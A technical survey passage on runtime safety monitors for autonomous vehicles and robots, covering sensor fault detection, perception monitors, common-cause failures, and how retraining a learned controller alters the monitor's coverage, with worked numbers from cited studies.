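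For the most serious faults, such as a broken power line, the lidar switches off without sending a warning, so the driving computer has to detect that the messages have stopped.

A timeout misses the frozen camera described earlier, but the monitor can detect it by comparing images. Random noise makes two real images differ slightly even when nothing moves, so an exact copy indicates a fault. Plausibility limits catch physically impossible values. If the measured distance to a pedestrian drops from 30 metres to 5 in a tenth of a second, the closing speed would be 250 metres per second, so the measurement must be wrong.

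### Wrong values

Many wrong values are physically possible, so the monitor needs something to compare them with. *Fault Detection and Identification in the Doubled Attitude and Heading Reference System* defines a residual as the difference between two measurements or estimates of the same physical quantity.

Suppose a monitor predicts a car's speed from inertial and satellite data and compares it with the wheel sensors:

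r = v_predicted − v_measured

The monitor checks r ten times a second and raises an alarm when r is above h or below −h. Without a fault, r follows a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. Then a fault makes the wheel sensors read too low, by an amount that grows by 0.5 m/s every second. If the stopping-distance rule uses the wheel speed, it underestimates the distance the car needs. The last column gives this underestimate for a car at 50 km/h on a dry road.

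| Threshold h | False alarms | Time until the drift reaches h | Stopping-distance error at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 1,600 an hour | 0.8 s | 1.0 m |
| 0.6 m/s | 97 an hour | 1.2 s | 1.5 m |
| 0.8 m/s | 2.3 an hour | 1.6 s | 1.9 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1 in 48 hours | 2.0 s | 2.4 m |

Random variation usually triggers the alarm somewhat earlier. But only the highest threshold has a tolerable false-alarm rate, and by the time the drift reaches it, the error exceeds the 2-metre margin in the pedestrian rule described above.

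Averaging the last four residuals improves this trade-off by reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 m/s. With a threshold of 0.5 m/s, the monitor raises no more false alarms than in the last row, but it detects the drift after about 1.15 seconds, when the stopping-distance error is 1.4 metres. This calculation also assumes independent errors. On a wet road, a spinning wheel can disturb the residual for several seconds, and averaging four readings won't remove the disturbance.

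Detection time also depends on the shape of the fault. A sudden jump of 3 m/s exceeds every threshold in the table at the next check. With a constant offset of 0.3 m/s, a monitor using the 1.0 m/s threshold would take about seven minutes on average to raise an alarm, but the stopping distance would be wrong by only 0.7 metres. *A Weighted-Transfer Domain-Adaptation Network Applied to Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Fault Diagnosis* adds offsets, drifts and momentary errors to drone sensor data to test fault detection.

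Comparing two signals of the same quantity can reveal a fault but not which signal is wrong. The study of doubled attitude systems, which measure an aircraft's orientation, therefore uses three signals to identify the faulty one. These systems have only two units, so the study also calculates each unit's rotation rate from the orientation angles that the unit reports. This avoids the cost of a third unit, but losing a unit also means losing the signal calculated from its angles.

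### Misread data from a healthy sensor

A monitor can detect a misread image by comparing the network's output with data from another sensor. For example, a radar may detect an object 20 metres ahead where the camera network found none. But the radar may be wrong. Possenti and colleagues describe how radar signals bounce off nearby structures and produce ghost targets, so a car that braked at every disagreement would sometimes brake when nothing was there.

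Another way is to measure how unfamiliar the input is compared with the training data. *When Does Score Fusion Help?* tests this on camera and lidar data, with animals, debris and bicycle racks among the unfamiliar objects. It limits the false-alarm rate statistically. If a detector has a certain false-alarm rate on N familiar samples, then with probability 1 − δ its true rate is higher by at most

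b = √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )

With 241,346 lidar samples and δ = 0.05, b is about 0.25 percentage points. The formula assumes independent samples, but samples from the same drive tend to be alike, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Neither this bound nor the earlier false-alarm bound limits missed hazards, because a network can misread a scene that looks familiar.

### Which faults cause collisions

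Researchers find out which faults most need a monitor by injecting them and watching how the car drives. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) changed the information that passes from perception to control, without simulating the sensors. They ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with injected errors.

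Five of the six error types significantly raised the odds of a collision: missed objects, blind regions, nonexistent objects, angular drift in position, and delayed information. Delays were also the most harmful error in the Dual Stress tests. The sixth type, linear drift in position, brought the car closer to other vehicles but did not significantly increase collisions. These differences may depend on the setting, because all the simulations used one type of intersection with crossing vehicles. On a narrow street, the same linear drift could cause a collision.

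*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) presents FADE, a program that searches for camera and lidar faults that make the Apollo system drive unsafely. Runs averaged 51 safety violations with a lidar "line fault", 39 with rain on the camera lens and lidar, and 0.2 with mist. FADE searches for the worst cases, so these counts don't measure how often such faults cause accidents on the road.

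Both studies measure the harm from faults, not how often or how quickly a monitor detects each type. Possenti and colleagues have released software with 94 routines for injecting faults (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar), most with several levels of severity. The software labels every faulty frame, so researchers could use it to calculate a monitor's detection rate and delay for each type of fault. Possenti and colleagues demonstrate the faults on recorded data but do not test any detectors. They also say that developers train most diagnostic models on data dominated by bad weather, with few examples of hardware or software faults.

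### Whether a missed object makes the plan dangerous

Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a car can't make an emergency manoeuvre for every perception error. Failing to detect a pedestrian on the planned path could be fatal, but missing a parked car far from it doesn't affect safety. Their monitor, SPARQ, therefore assesses whether the car's current plan would still be safe if the missed object were there.

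They created the training data from recorded drives in Las Vegas:

1. They removed a road user from a recorded scene to simulate a missed detection. In some cases, they added one to the true scene instead.
2. A planner, which could not see the missing road user, produced possible paths for the car.
3. A program scored each path in the complete scene. Avoiding collisions counted most, followed by staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and keeping to the speed limit.
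4. A neural network learned to sort the paths into safe, risky and safety-critical. Its inputs were the incomplete scene, the path, and the state of the missing road user, such as position and speed.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared SPARQ with three worst-case methods. Two use reachability analysis and reject any path that enters the area the missed road user could reach. The third treats the situation as a game in which both vehicles try to collide. The numbers below are calculated from the published precision and recall and scaled to 100 safety-critical paths.

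| Method | Safety-critical paths flagged (of 100) | Other paths flagged as safety-critical |
|---|---|---|
| SPARQ | 92 | 36 |
| Reachable area, constant speed | 92 | 171 |
| Reachable area, changing speed | 99 | 231 |
| Collision game | 94 | 315 |

SPARQ missed eight critical paths, while the most cautious method missed one, but SPARQ raised far fewer false alarms. It was also fast enough to use while driving, since it checked about 256 paths in 0.024 seconds and proposed a safer one in another 0.006 seconds. In one example, it moved the car into the next lane to avoid a vehicle that the perception system had missed. In another, with a kerb on one side and a car on the other, it steered the car off the road, which broke a rule but avoided a collision.

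The comparison somewhat favours SPARQ. It learned from the same scoring program that supplied the correct answers in the test, while the other methods used a different model of how vehicles move. Chakraborty and colleagues say this difference is why the cautious methods missed some critical cases. The scoring program also assumed that pedestrians keep a constant velocity, so a path could count as safe even if a pedestrian might suddenly turn into it.

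A larger limitation is that SPARQ relies on another monitor to detect the missed object and estimate its position and speed. If that monitor found 60% of missed pedestrians, the two together would flag at most about 55% of the dangerous paths (0.60 × 0.92), assuming SPARQ did equally well on the pedestrians found. The published test also scored paths in recorded scenes, so it does not measure how many collisions the repaired paths would prevent.

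### A perception monitor with readable rules

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) tried to predict perception errors from driving conditions and to express the predictions as rules that people can read. Their monitor uses the weather, the type of road, the time of day, and image properties such as brightness, contrast and blur. They trained it on 6,127 road images to identify the conditions under which an object detector tends to miss objects.

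The monitor groups images taken in similar conditions. Each group has a typical example, or prototype, p, and the rules are "fuzzy" because an image can belong to a group to a greater or lesser degree. For an image with conditions o, the degree of membership is

μ = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖²/σ²)

where ‖o − p‖ is the distance between the conditions and the prototype, and σ describes how spread out the group is. An image identical to the prototype has a membership of 1, and one at distance σ has a membership of 0.5.

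Training produced ten groups, each with one rule. Eight rules predicted reliable detection and two predicted missed objects. In simplified form, one of those two applies to dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights. The other applies to certain overcast daytime images of city streets. An engineer can look at the typical image for a rule, judge whether the rule makes sense, and prohibit use of the detector in the conditions it describes.

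Salvi and colleagues tested the monitor on images from the permitted conditions, using the same three measures as the earlier emergency-braking test. They first counted every missed object as an error, then counted only hazardous misses, such as failing to detect a car stopped directly ahead.

| Monitor | All misses: safety gain | All misses: residual hazard | All misses: availability cost | Hazardous misses: safety gain | Hazardous misses: residual hazard | Hazardous misses: availability cost |
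|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

The fuzzy monitor had the lowest availability cost but also the lowest safety gain. It flagged about 4% of the images with a missed object and none of those with a hazardous miss. Its safety gain for hazardous misses was therefore zero, the same as for a monitor that never raises an alarm, but its availability cost was 3%. The neural network caught most of the hazardous misses but raised false alarms on 77% of the images.

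Salvi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their monitor improves safety. They attribute the small gain to the permitted conditions, which already exclude the two unreliable groups and leave few errors for the monitor to catch. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their first test, in which about 40% of the remaining images still contained a missed object. The zero for hazardous misses is less certain, because there were only about a dozen such images. The table is also inconsistent. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but when all misses are counted, the total ranges from 0.40 to 0.47, so small differences between monitors mean little.

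The rules also feed into a safety calculation for a stopped car ahead, which gives about five hazardous misses per 10,000 frames, or 18 an hour at ten frames a second. The figure is deliberately pessimistic because it treats each missed frame as a crash, although a crash in this scenario takes 14 missed frames in a row. The true rate is lower and depends on how often that many misses occur in a row.

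### Monitors that share the controller's sensors

A monitor that shares the controller's camera or perception network can fail at the same time as the controller. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables both the main system and its protection. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) shows more generally that guarantees about switching to a fallback can fail when the monitor's measurements are corrupted.

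Engineers usually give the monitor separate sensors. *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* describes one arrangement in which the main system uses cameras and radar and a backup system uses only lidar. The extra sensors make the vehicle more expensive, and some backup systems still share sensors with the main one, so a single faulty sensor can affect both.

Separate sensors can fail together. Suppose the controller's sensor and the monitor's sensor are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are unavailable 0.01% of the time. If a shared cause also disables both 0.1% of the time, the total is about 0.11%, eleven times as much. Adding a third sensor with the same weakness would reduce the total only to about 0.1%.

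Three possible shared causes show how much the choice of sensor matters:

- Glare from a low sun can blind two cameras that point the same way. Radar doesn't depend on visible light, so it helps here.
- Rain affects all three kinds of sensor. Possenti and colleagues note that water scatters light in front of cameras and lidar and weakens radar signals at the sensor's cover.
- Power loss can silence every sensor on the same supply, whatever its type. Only a separate supply helps.

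According to *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, dense fog weakens the light of a common type of lidar by 50 to 100 decibels per kilometre. Light that reflects off a pedestrian 40 metres away travels 80 metres in total, so only about 16–40% of the usual signal returns. By the same calculation, heavy rain, at 1 to 2 decibels per kilometre, removes less than 4% of the signal. Yet *Bounded Graph Conditioning for LiDAR 3D Object Detection Under Sensor Degradation* cites measurements on real roads in which lidar returns dropped substantially as rain increased. Losses along the light's path are too small to explain that drop. Water on the sensor's window may contribute, and so may light that raindrops reflect back to the sensor, which *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation* also describes.

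Combining data from several sensors can also hide a fault. Possenti and colleagues point out that systems that do this often give less weight to a degraded sensor without identifying it. The car may then drive well with one sensor failing, until the next fault leaves it with no working sensor. A monitor should therefore raise an alarm when the first sensor fails, even if the car still detects everything around it.

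### Driving on after a sensor fails

Once a monitor has identified the fault, the vehicle can switch to a controller trained for it. *Fault-Diagnosis-Aware Adaptive Policy Switching for Robust Map-Free Mobile Robot Navigation* tests this on a robot that steers by lidar. The table gives the robot's success rate at one level of fault severity.

| Fault | Normal controller | Controller trained on many faults | Controller trained on this fault |
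|---|---|---|---|
| Missing lidar data | 45% | 86% | 93% |
| Noise | 48% | 89% | 95% |
| Ghost objects | 58% | 90% | 94% |
| Clipped measurements | 48% | 86% | 91% |
| Late lidar data | 52% | 85% | 91% |
| Late control commands | 49% | 88% | 89% |

When lidar data was missing, controllers trained for other faults succeeded only about 47% of the time on average, so a wrong diagnosis often leads to failure. If wrong diagnoses are spread evenly among the other faults, the diagnosis must be right about 85% of the time for switching controllers to outperform the controller trained on many faults.

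In a separate comparison, the robot collided in 12.5% of attempts when it used a controller trained on many faults and in 8.7% when it used diagnosis and switching. A safety-oriented version of the switching method reduced collisions to 6.8%, but the share of attempts in which the robot ran out of time rose from 1.0% to 4.1%. Waiting is safer for such a robot than for a car in traffic.

What a car can still do depends on which sensor it has lost. Without a camera, lidar can still measure the distance to an obstacle, but the car can no longer see the colour of a traffic light. It should therefore avoid junctions with traffic lights unless it receives the signal by radio. Without lidar, the car may keep driving if the remaining sensors can detect pedestrians far enough ahead. The highest speed at which it can still stop is

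v_max = a·( √(t² + 2(R − m)/a) − t )

where R is the distance at which the remaining sensors reliably detect a pedestrian, m is the margin for errors, t is the delay before braking and a is the deceleration. With m = 2 metres and t = 0.5 seconds:

| Remaining detection distance | Highest speed, dry road (7 m/s²) | Highest speed, slippery road (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 71 km/h | 56 km/h |
| 20 m | 46 km/h | 37 km/h |
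| 10 m | 28 km/h | 22 km/h |

These limits apply only to a pedestrian already in view. A limit can also be so low that it is unreasonable for the car to keep driving. On a motorway, a car limited to 46 km/h endangers the traffic behind it and should leave the road at the next safe place. To pull over, it needs working side and rear sensors.

If no remaining sensor can detect a pedestrian, the car has to stop using its last good measurements. Stopping from 50 km/h on a dry road takes about 2.5 seconds, including the half-second delay. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second covers almost 4 metres in that time, enough to step from the pavement into the car's path.

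## How further training of the controller changes what the monitor catches

Developers often continue training a controller after they have built and tested its monitor. If the new version crashes half as often without the monitor, the monitored car will also crash half as often only if the monitor still prevents the same share of crashes. In at least one simulation experiment, that share changed after further training.

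### The accident equation

The crash rate of a monitored vehicle depends on two numbers:

vehicle crash rate = controller crash rate × (1 − coverage)

The controller crash rate is the number of crashes per kilometre with the monitor switched off. Coverage is, as before, the share of those crashes that the monitor prevents. If a controller would crash ten times per million kilometres and coverage is 90%, the vehicle crashes once per million kilometres. The equation leaves out crashes that the monitor causes.

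Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, argue that coverage depends on the controller as well as the monitor. They therefore call it an illusory shortcut to measure coverage once in extensive simulations and then check only how often each new controller gets into danger. The shortcut appeals to engineers because a well-monitored vehicle rarely crashes, so measuring its crash rate directly would take much more testing.

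A monitor handles some hazards better than others, so its coverage depends on which hazards the controller creates. Suppose hazard type i would cause λᵢ crashes per million kilometres, and the monitor prevents a share cᵢ of them. Then

coverage = Σ λᵢ·cᵢ ÷ Σ λᵢ

The following numbers are invented. The monitor stays the same, and two different updates both make the controller safer on its own.

| Crashes per million km | Old controller | Update A | Update B |
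|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting something ahead (monitor prevents 95%) | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Pulling out in front of another car (monitor prevents 20%) | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Controller alone, total | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| Coverage | 80% | 57.5% | 50% |
| Vehicle with monitor | 20 | 17 | 25 |

Update A lowers coverage but makes the vehicle slightly safer, because it removes hazards and adds none. Update B halves the controller's crash rate, but the vehicle crashes 25% more often because the controller pulls out in front of other cars more than it did before. The vehicle becomes less safe only if some hazards become more common or harder for the monitor to handle, so a fall in coverage is not a problem in itself.

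Small changes in coverage matter more when it is high. A fall from 99% to 98% doubles the share of crashes that the monitor fails to prevent, so the controller's own crash rate has to halve to keep the vehicle as safe as before.

### An experiment with five versions of a controller

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in CARLA. Their controller learned to drive from camera images by reinforcement learning, and they saved five versions during training, C1 to C5. The monitor, which used no machine learning, compared two successive lidar scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object, and braked if the object came within the braking distance.

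They tested every version in the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations. Normal traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The other three levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

Each scenario ran first without the monitor, until the car crashed or reached its destination. The simulator then replayed the same drive and recorded the monitor's alarms, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. With earlier braking, a false alarm might have slowed the car and kept it from meeting the hazard, and the test would have credited the monitor with preventing a crash that it avoided only by luck.

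The table compares C2 and C5, the two versions that crashed least on their own. All the rates are crashes per kilometre.

| Traffic | C2 alone | C5 alone | Coverage, C2 | Coverage, C5 | C2 with monitor | C5 with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 | 0.29 | 76% | 57% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 73% | 54% | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 75% | 60% | 0.173 | 0.204 |
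| Twice as many of both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 74% | 60% | 0.192 | 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, C5 crashed 26% less than C2 without the monitor, but 18% more with it. Coverage would have had to stay above 66% for the monitored car to be as safe as before. Crashes that the monitor could prevent fell from 0.52 to 0.31 per kilometre, while those it could not prevent rose from 0.17 to 0.20. As with update B, the controller created fewer easy hazards but more difficult ones.

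An engineer who measured coverage with C2 and reused it for C5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four traffic levels. The actual rate was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

Further training did not always make the vehicle less safe. The monitored car averaged about 0.256 crashes per kilometre with C1, the first version, and clearly fewer with C5. The controller itself also improved unevenly, with C3 crashing more than C2 at every traffic level.

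With twice the vehicles, the monitor's false alarms also doubled, from 0.4% of safe moments with C1 to 0.8% with C5. At ten checks a second, that is about 144 false alarms an hour with C1 and 288 with C5. A passenger would notice this change, but the accident equation doesn't include it.

### How far the result carries

The published rates have no error margins. Each traffic level had 600 scenarios, so each rate comes from at most 600 crashes. With samples of that size, chance could easily explain the 4% increase in normal traffic and might explain the 18% increase with more vehicles. Chance is less likely to explain the average increase of 13%, and the falls in coverage are far too large for chance to explain. But all five versions came from a single training run, and another run might have produced a different pattern.

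Coverage was lowest with twice as many pedestrians, but the results don't separate pedestrian crashes from other crashes. A lidar monitor that tracks objects between two scans might be worse at detecting people who step out suddenly, or the missed crashes might have involved other vehicles.

Terrosi and colleagues stress that the controller was immature. Even C5 crashed about once every two to three and a half kilometres. A mature controller has far fewer faults left to remove, so further training could change the monitor's coverage more or less than it did in this test. The researchers offer the result as proof that the effect can occur, but don't estimate how common it is.

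The monitor also could not cause crashes in this set-up. In real traffic, a better controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that make the monitor brake hard, and a following car might then hit the vehicle from behind. This is another way a safer controller could make a vehicle less safe. On the other hand, a monitor that could brake more than two seconds before a crash might have prevented some of the crashes this one missed.

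### Neural Simplex

The monitor in that experiment took no part in training. *Neural Simplex*, by contrast, uses the monitor's interventions to improve the controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, retrain the learned controller while the fallback is in control. Each retraining step works as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, but the machine carries out the fallback's action instead.
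2. A simulation predicts what the proposed action would have done in the next time step.
3. If the action would have led to an unrecoverable state, it receives a large negative reward. Otherwise it receives the usual reward for performance.
4. The training algorithm uses this result to update the controller.

The controller could instead learn to copy the fallback, but Phan and colleagues warn that it might then perform as poorly as the fallback.

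The original Simplex architecture disabled the learned controller after an unsafe proposal until somebody re-enabled it. *Neural Simplex* returns control to the learned controller automatically. In one test, a simulated rover drives at up to 0.8 metres per second and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared. At full speed, the monitor switches to the fallback if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. This distance includes 0.2 metres for braking, 0.2 metres as a safety distance and 0.01 metres for gaps between the sensors. The learned controller regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which prevents rapid switching.

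In the other tests, the monitor simulates the learned controller for ten steps and returns control if no further intervention would be needed. The choice between these rules affects performance but not safety.

The rover had to reach a target among 12 fixed obstacles. After 5 million steps of initial training, Phan and colleagues ran it from 10,000 random starting positions with the monitor active. The fallback took over in 456 runs, which produced about 71,000 retraining updates. They then tested each version of the controller from the same 1,000 starting positions without the fallback, and ended a run if the monitor would have intervened.

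| Controller | Interventions | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 retraining updates | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 22 | 970 |
| 3 million more updates of initial training | 78 | 43 | 879 |

After retraining, interventions fell from 100 to 8 per 1,000 runs, and the rover reached its target more often. Ordinary training achieved much less with about 40 times as many updates. Phan and colleagues attribute the difference to the retraining data, which came mainly from situations close to the monitor's switching boundary, whereas each run of ordinary training began at a random position.

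The obstacles never moved and were the same in training and testing, so the figures don't show how well the improvement would carry over to a busy street.

Another test used an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Nobody can take insulin back after an overdose, so the fallback can only switch off the pump, and the monitor must intervene while this is still enough to keep blood sugar from falling too low. Before retraining, the controller needed an intervention in all 1,000 test runs, and afterwards in none. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, interventions fell from 976 to zero. But Phan and colleagues had deliberately stopped the initial training early on both tasks, which left a lot of room for improvement.

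*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) similarly uses a monitor's warnings as training data to repair a neural controller together with its safety certificate.

### Coverage when the monitor supplies the lessons

If the assumptions behind the switching proof hold, the monitor has 100% coverage and the vehicle never crashes, no matter how the controller changes. The problem Terrosi and colleagues found comes from hazards outside those assumptions. The monitor does not react to these hazards, so retraining the controller on the monitor's interventions teaches it nothing about them.

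Suppose that in 1,000 runs the monitor prevents 100 crashes, and five more happen because of moving obstacles that its model leaves out. Coverage is 100/105, or 95%. Retraining the controller reduces the number of crashes the monitor has to prevent to eight, as in the rover test, but the other five still happen. Coverage falls to 8/13, or 62%, even though the vehicle is as safe as before. An engineer who applied the old coverage to the 13 remaining hazards would expect 0.6 crashes instead of five.

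Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training on a monitor's alarms would make the loss of coverage worse, but they leave the question to future research. In this invented example it would, because the retraining removes only hazards that the monitor already handles.

### Learning to avoid hazards or to rely on rescue

A controller that trains with an active monitor may learn to depend on it. For example, the safety filter described earlier limits a robot to 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre from a wall. If the robot's controller proposes 0.6 or 2 metres per second, the filter reduces either speed to 0.5. The outcome and the reward are the same, so the controller has no reason to prefer the less dangerous proposal.

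*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) explains that some training algorithms therefore overvalue unsafe proposals. The filter also keeps the robot away from near-collisions, so the controller never learns what to do in one.

Researchers can test a controller with the filter on and off to find out whether it has learned to avoid hazards or to rely on the filter. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) did this in *CBF-RL* with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. During training, they penalized some of the controllers whenever they proposed an action that the filter would correct. The table gives the success rate in 1,000 random test scenes.

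| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | — | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | — | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

While the filter was on, the controller trained with only the filter performed almost perfectly and was indistinguishable from the controller that had also received penalties. With the filter off, the filter-only controller did worse than one that had never had a filter.

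The controller learned mostly from the penalty, since adding the filter during training raised its success rate in tests without the filter by less than one percentage point. The filter still prevented collisions during training. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's movement and tested without the filter, the controller trained with both succeeded in 91.7% of scenes, compared with 87.6% for the one trained with only the penalty.

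The penalty worked less well with several robots. Gadipudi and colleagues tested it in simulations in which three robots crossed each other's paths. After the researchers removed the filter, at least one collision occurred in 23% to 67% of episodes when the controllers set acceleration, depending on the number of obstacles and how much each robot could sense. With a single robot, the figure was at most 4%. In the more crowded scenes, few robots reached their goals, because every route passed close to something and incurred the penalty.

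Gadipudi and colleagues propose a different remedy. They train the controller to learn the value only of actions that the robots actually carried out. They also generate artificial near-collisions, run the filter on each one, and train the controller to imitate the filter's output. Without the filter, robots that could sense only their immediate surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes.

In the hardest setting, with three robots and four obstacles, a standard algorithm trained with the filter collided in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was removed. Learning only from executed actions reduced this to 8%, and adding the artificial near-collisions reduced it to zero. With 16 robots instead of three, the complete method collided in 7% of episodes, while the version without the artificial near-collisions collided in all of them.

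Phan and colleagues had found a similar effect on the pole-balancing task. They replaced each unsafe proposal with the fallback's action and trained the controller on the replacement. The controller then made an unsafe proposal in all 1,000 test runs, on average after about 15 of the 500 steps. A controller trained with penalties for unsafe proposals made none. This test was stricter than Gadipudi and colleagues' because it counted unsafe proposals rather than collisions, so the two failure rates are not comparable.

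*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training value estimates on the executed action, since otherwise the algorithm credits an outcome to an action that was never taken. It also warns that a controller trained this way may rely on the filter. The experiments support both points. Training on executed actions gives correct values, but the controller also has to learn which actions it should not have proposed, either from penalties or from the filter's corrections.

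### When reliance is acceptable

A controller's reliance on the filter may not matter if the filter always stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained and deployed with the same filter can eventually perform as well as the best safe controller. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps the training filter on, and argues that the controller learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections.

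The proof assumes a filter that prevents every violation and intervenes no more than necessary. A real filter can fail, for example when it loses a sensor. Suppose the filter in Yang and colleagues' experiment were unavailable in 1% of runs. The controller trained with only the filter would then fail in about 1.8% of runs (0.99 × 1.2% + 0.01 × 61.3%), and the controller that had also received penalties would fail in about 1.1%. With the filter always on, the rates would be 1.2% and 1.0%, so most of the gap between the two controllers comes from the few runs without the filter.

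### Tests to repeat after each update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to assess the controller and monitor together whenever the controller changes. Their experiment and the filter tests suggest three checks:

1. Run the new controller in simulation with the monitor off. This gives its own crash rate and shows whether it has come to rely on the monitor.
2. Replay the crashes from that test with the monitor on. This gives the new coverage, which engineers should also calculate for each type of hazard, because a stable average can hide a growing weakness.
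3. Run the complete vehicle with the monitor free to brake at any time. This includes false alarms and any crashes they cause.

Replaying crashes from older versions of the controller quickly shows whether an old fault has returned, but it can't measure the monitor's coverage of the new version because those crashes include none of the new version's hazards.

The proof for the switching rule and the fallback remains valid after an update to the controller. Engineers only have to check that the proof's assumptions still hold, for example that a larger neural network doesn't delay the monitor's calculations.

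A change to the monitor calls for the same three tests, including when the monitor retrains itself, as EvoEye does. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the controller's reward dropped when the program first updated its shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions, and recovered as the controller adapted. *Neural Simplex* is harder to test this way because it can update the controller at every time step while the fallback is in control. Its designers must either rely on the proof or hold back the retrained controller until it has passed the tests.

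Repeating these tests removes much of the reduction in testing gained by measuring the controller and monitor separately. Suppose a vehicle may crash at most once per 10 million kilometres, and its controller alone would crash once per 10,000. The monitor must then prevent at least 99.9% of the controller's crashes. To show this with 95% confidence, it has to prevent about 3,000 in a row, which the controller would need about 30 million simulated kilometres to produce. If an update halves the controller's crash rate, the monitor only has to prevent 99.8% of crashes, and about 1,500 are enough to show it, but producing them still takes about 30 million kilometres. Driving the complete vehicle that far without a crash would provide the same evidence. A simulator that searches for dangerous situations can find them sooner, but engineers then need to know how often each situation occurs on the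 road.

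## Trials on physical vehicles and records of accidents

Physical trials are usually far too short to measure how often a monitored vehicle crashes, but they can show whether a monitor still works with real tyres, sensors and onboard computers, which simulators may represent badly. Accident reports cover public roads, and investigators can often reconstruct how each protection failed, but they investigate only after something has gone wrong.

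### Racing cars with a one-second forecast

In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tested a monitor on a one-tenth-scale model racing car with four learned controllers. Two had learned to imitate a simple program that follows the centre of the track, one from camera images and the other from nine lidar distances. The other two had learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for progress around the track. All four trained on an empty track at an assumed speed of 1 metre per second, with no fallback. The controllers chose only the steering angle, while a separate program kept the speed constant.

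The monitor works in four steps, 20 times a second:

1. It calculates every position the car could reach in the next second if the current steering command stayed the same.
2. If any of these positions touches a wall or an obstacle, it repeats the calculation in finer steps, because a coarse calculation exaggerates the area the car could reach.
3. If the overlap remains, the fallback controller takes over and steers towards the widest gap.
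4. The learned controller regains control after it has proposed safe commands for 1.25 seconds.

This check is weaker than the switching rule in the earlier proof. It tests whether the learned command leads to a collision within a second, but not whether the fallback could still avoid one afterwards. Musau and colleagues acknowledge that the car can therefore reach a state where every option ends in a collision. They also did not verify the fallback.

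In simulation, a car made 1,440 one-minute drives with the monitor on, some with six traffic cones on the track. It collided in 93 of them, or 6.5%. Of these collisions, 53 happened when the two imitation controllers drove at 1.5 metres per second, 50% faster than in training. If the runs were spread evenly over the settings, about one in five of the imitation runs at that speed had a collision. Forecasting further ahead eliminated these collisions in later runs.

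The physical car had no collisions in 80 runs, but the learned controller was often not in control. The table shows the share of time each learned controller had control at 1 metre per second.

| Learned controller | Simulation, with cones | Simulation, no cones | Physical car, no cones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, imitation | 54% | 79% | 10% |
| Lidar, imitation | 61% | 95% | 16% |
| Lidar, reinforcement learning (SAC) | 13% | 11% | 11% |
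| Lidar, reinforcement learning (ARS) | 46% | 50% | 22% |

The drop occurred mainly because the laboratory was small. The simulated track was at least 2 metres wide, but most of the real one was less than a metre wide, so a one-second forecast often touched a wall. Musau and colleagues add that controllers trained in simulation performed poorly in the noisier real world. The 80 runs without a collision are therefore mostly evidence about the fallback. Even for the complete system, they are compatible with a true collision rate of almost 4% per run.

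SAC and ARS are two reinforcement learning algorithms. Musau and colleagues attribute the frequent interventions against the SAC controller to its reward for completing laps as fast as possible, which they say made it aggressive in bends. However, the ARS controller had the same reward and kept control about four times as long in simulation, so the reward alone cannot explain the difference.

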